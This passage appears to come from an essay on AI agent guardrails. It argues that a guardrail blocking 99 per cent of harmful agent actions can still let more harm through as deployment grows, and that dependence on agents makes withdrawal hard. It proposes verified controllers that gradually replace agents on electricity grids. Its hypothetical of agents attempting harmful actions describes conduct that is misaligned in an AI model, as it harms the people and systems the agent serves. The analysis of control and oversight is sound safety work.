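Success could also increase the remaining risk. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions a year and a guardrail stops 99 per cent of them, leaving 10. If companies then trust agents with 100 times as much work, 1,000 harmful actions a year will get through. Companies would also reorganise around the agents and dismiss the people who used to do the work, making it harder to withdraw the agents after an accident.

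A component can lead towards replacing the agent if it gradually takes over the agent's decisions. On an electricity grid, a verified controller could first reject dangerous commands, then handle routine switching, and eventually work with a narrow planning system instead of a general agent. A guardrail that only approves or blocks the agent's actions doesn't lead towards replacement by itself. The grid operator could keep replacement possible by requiring its suppliers to show regularly that the grid can run with the agent switched off.
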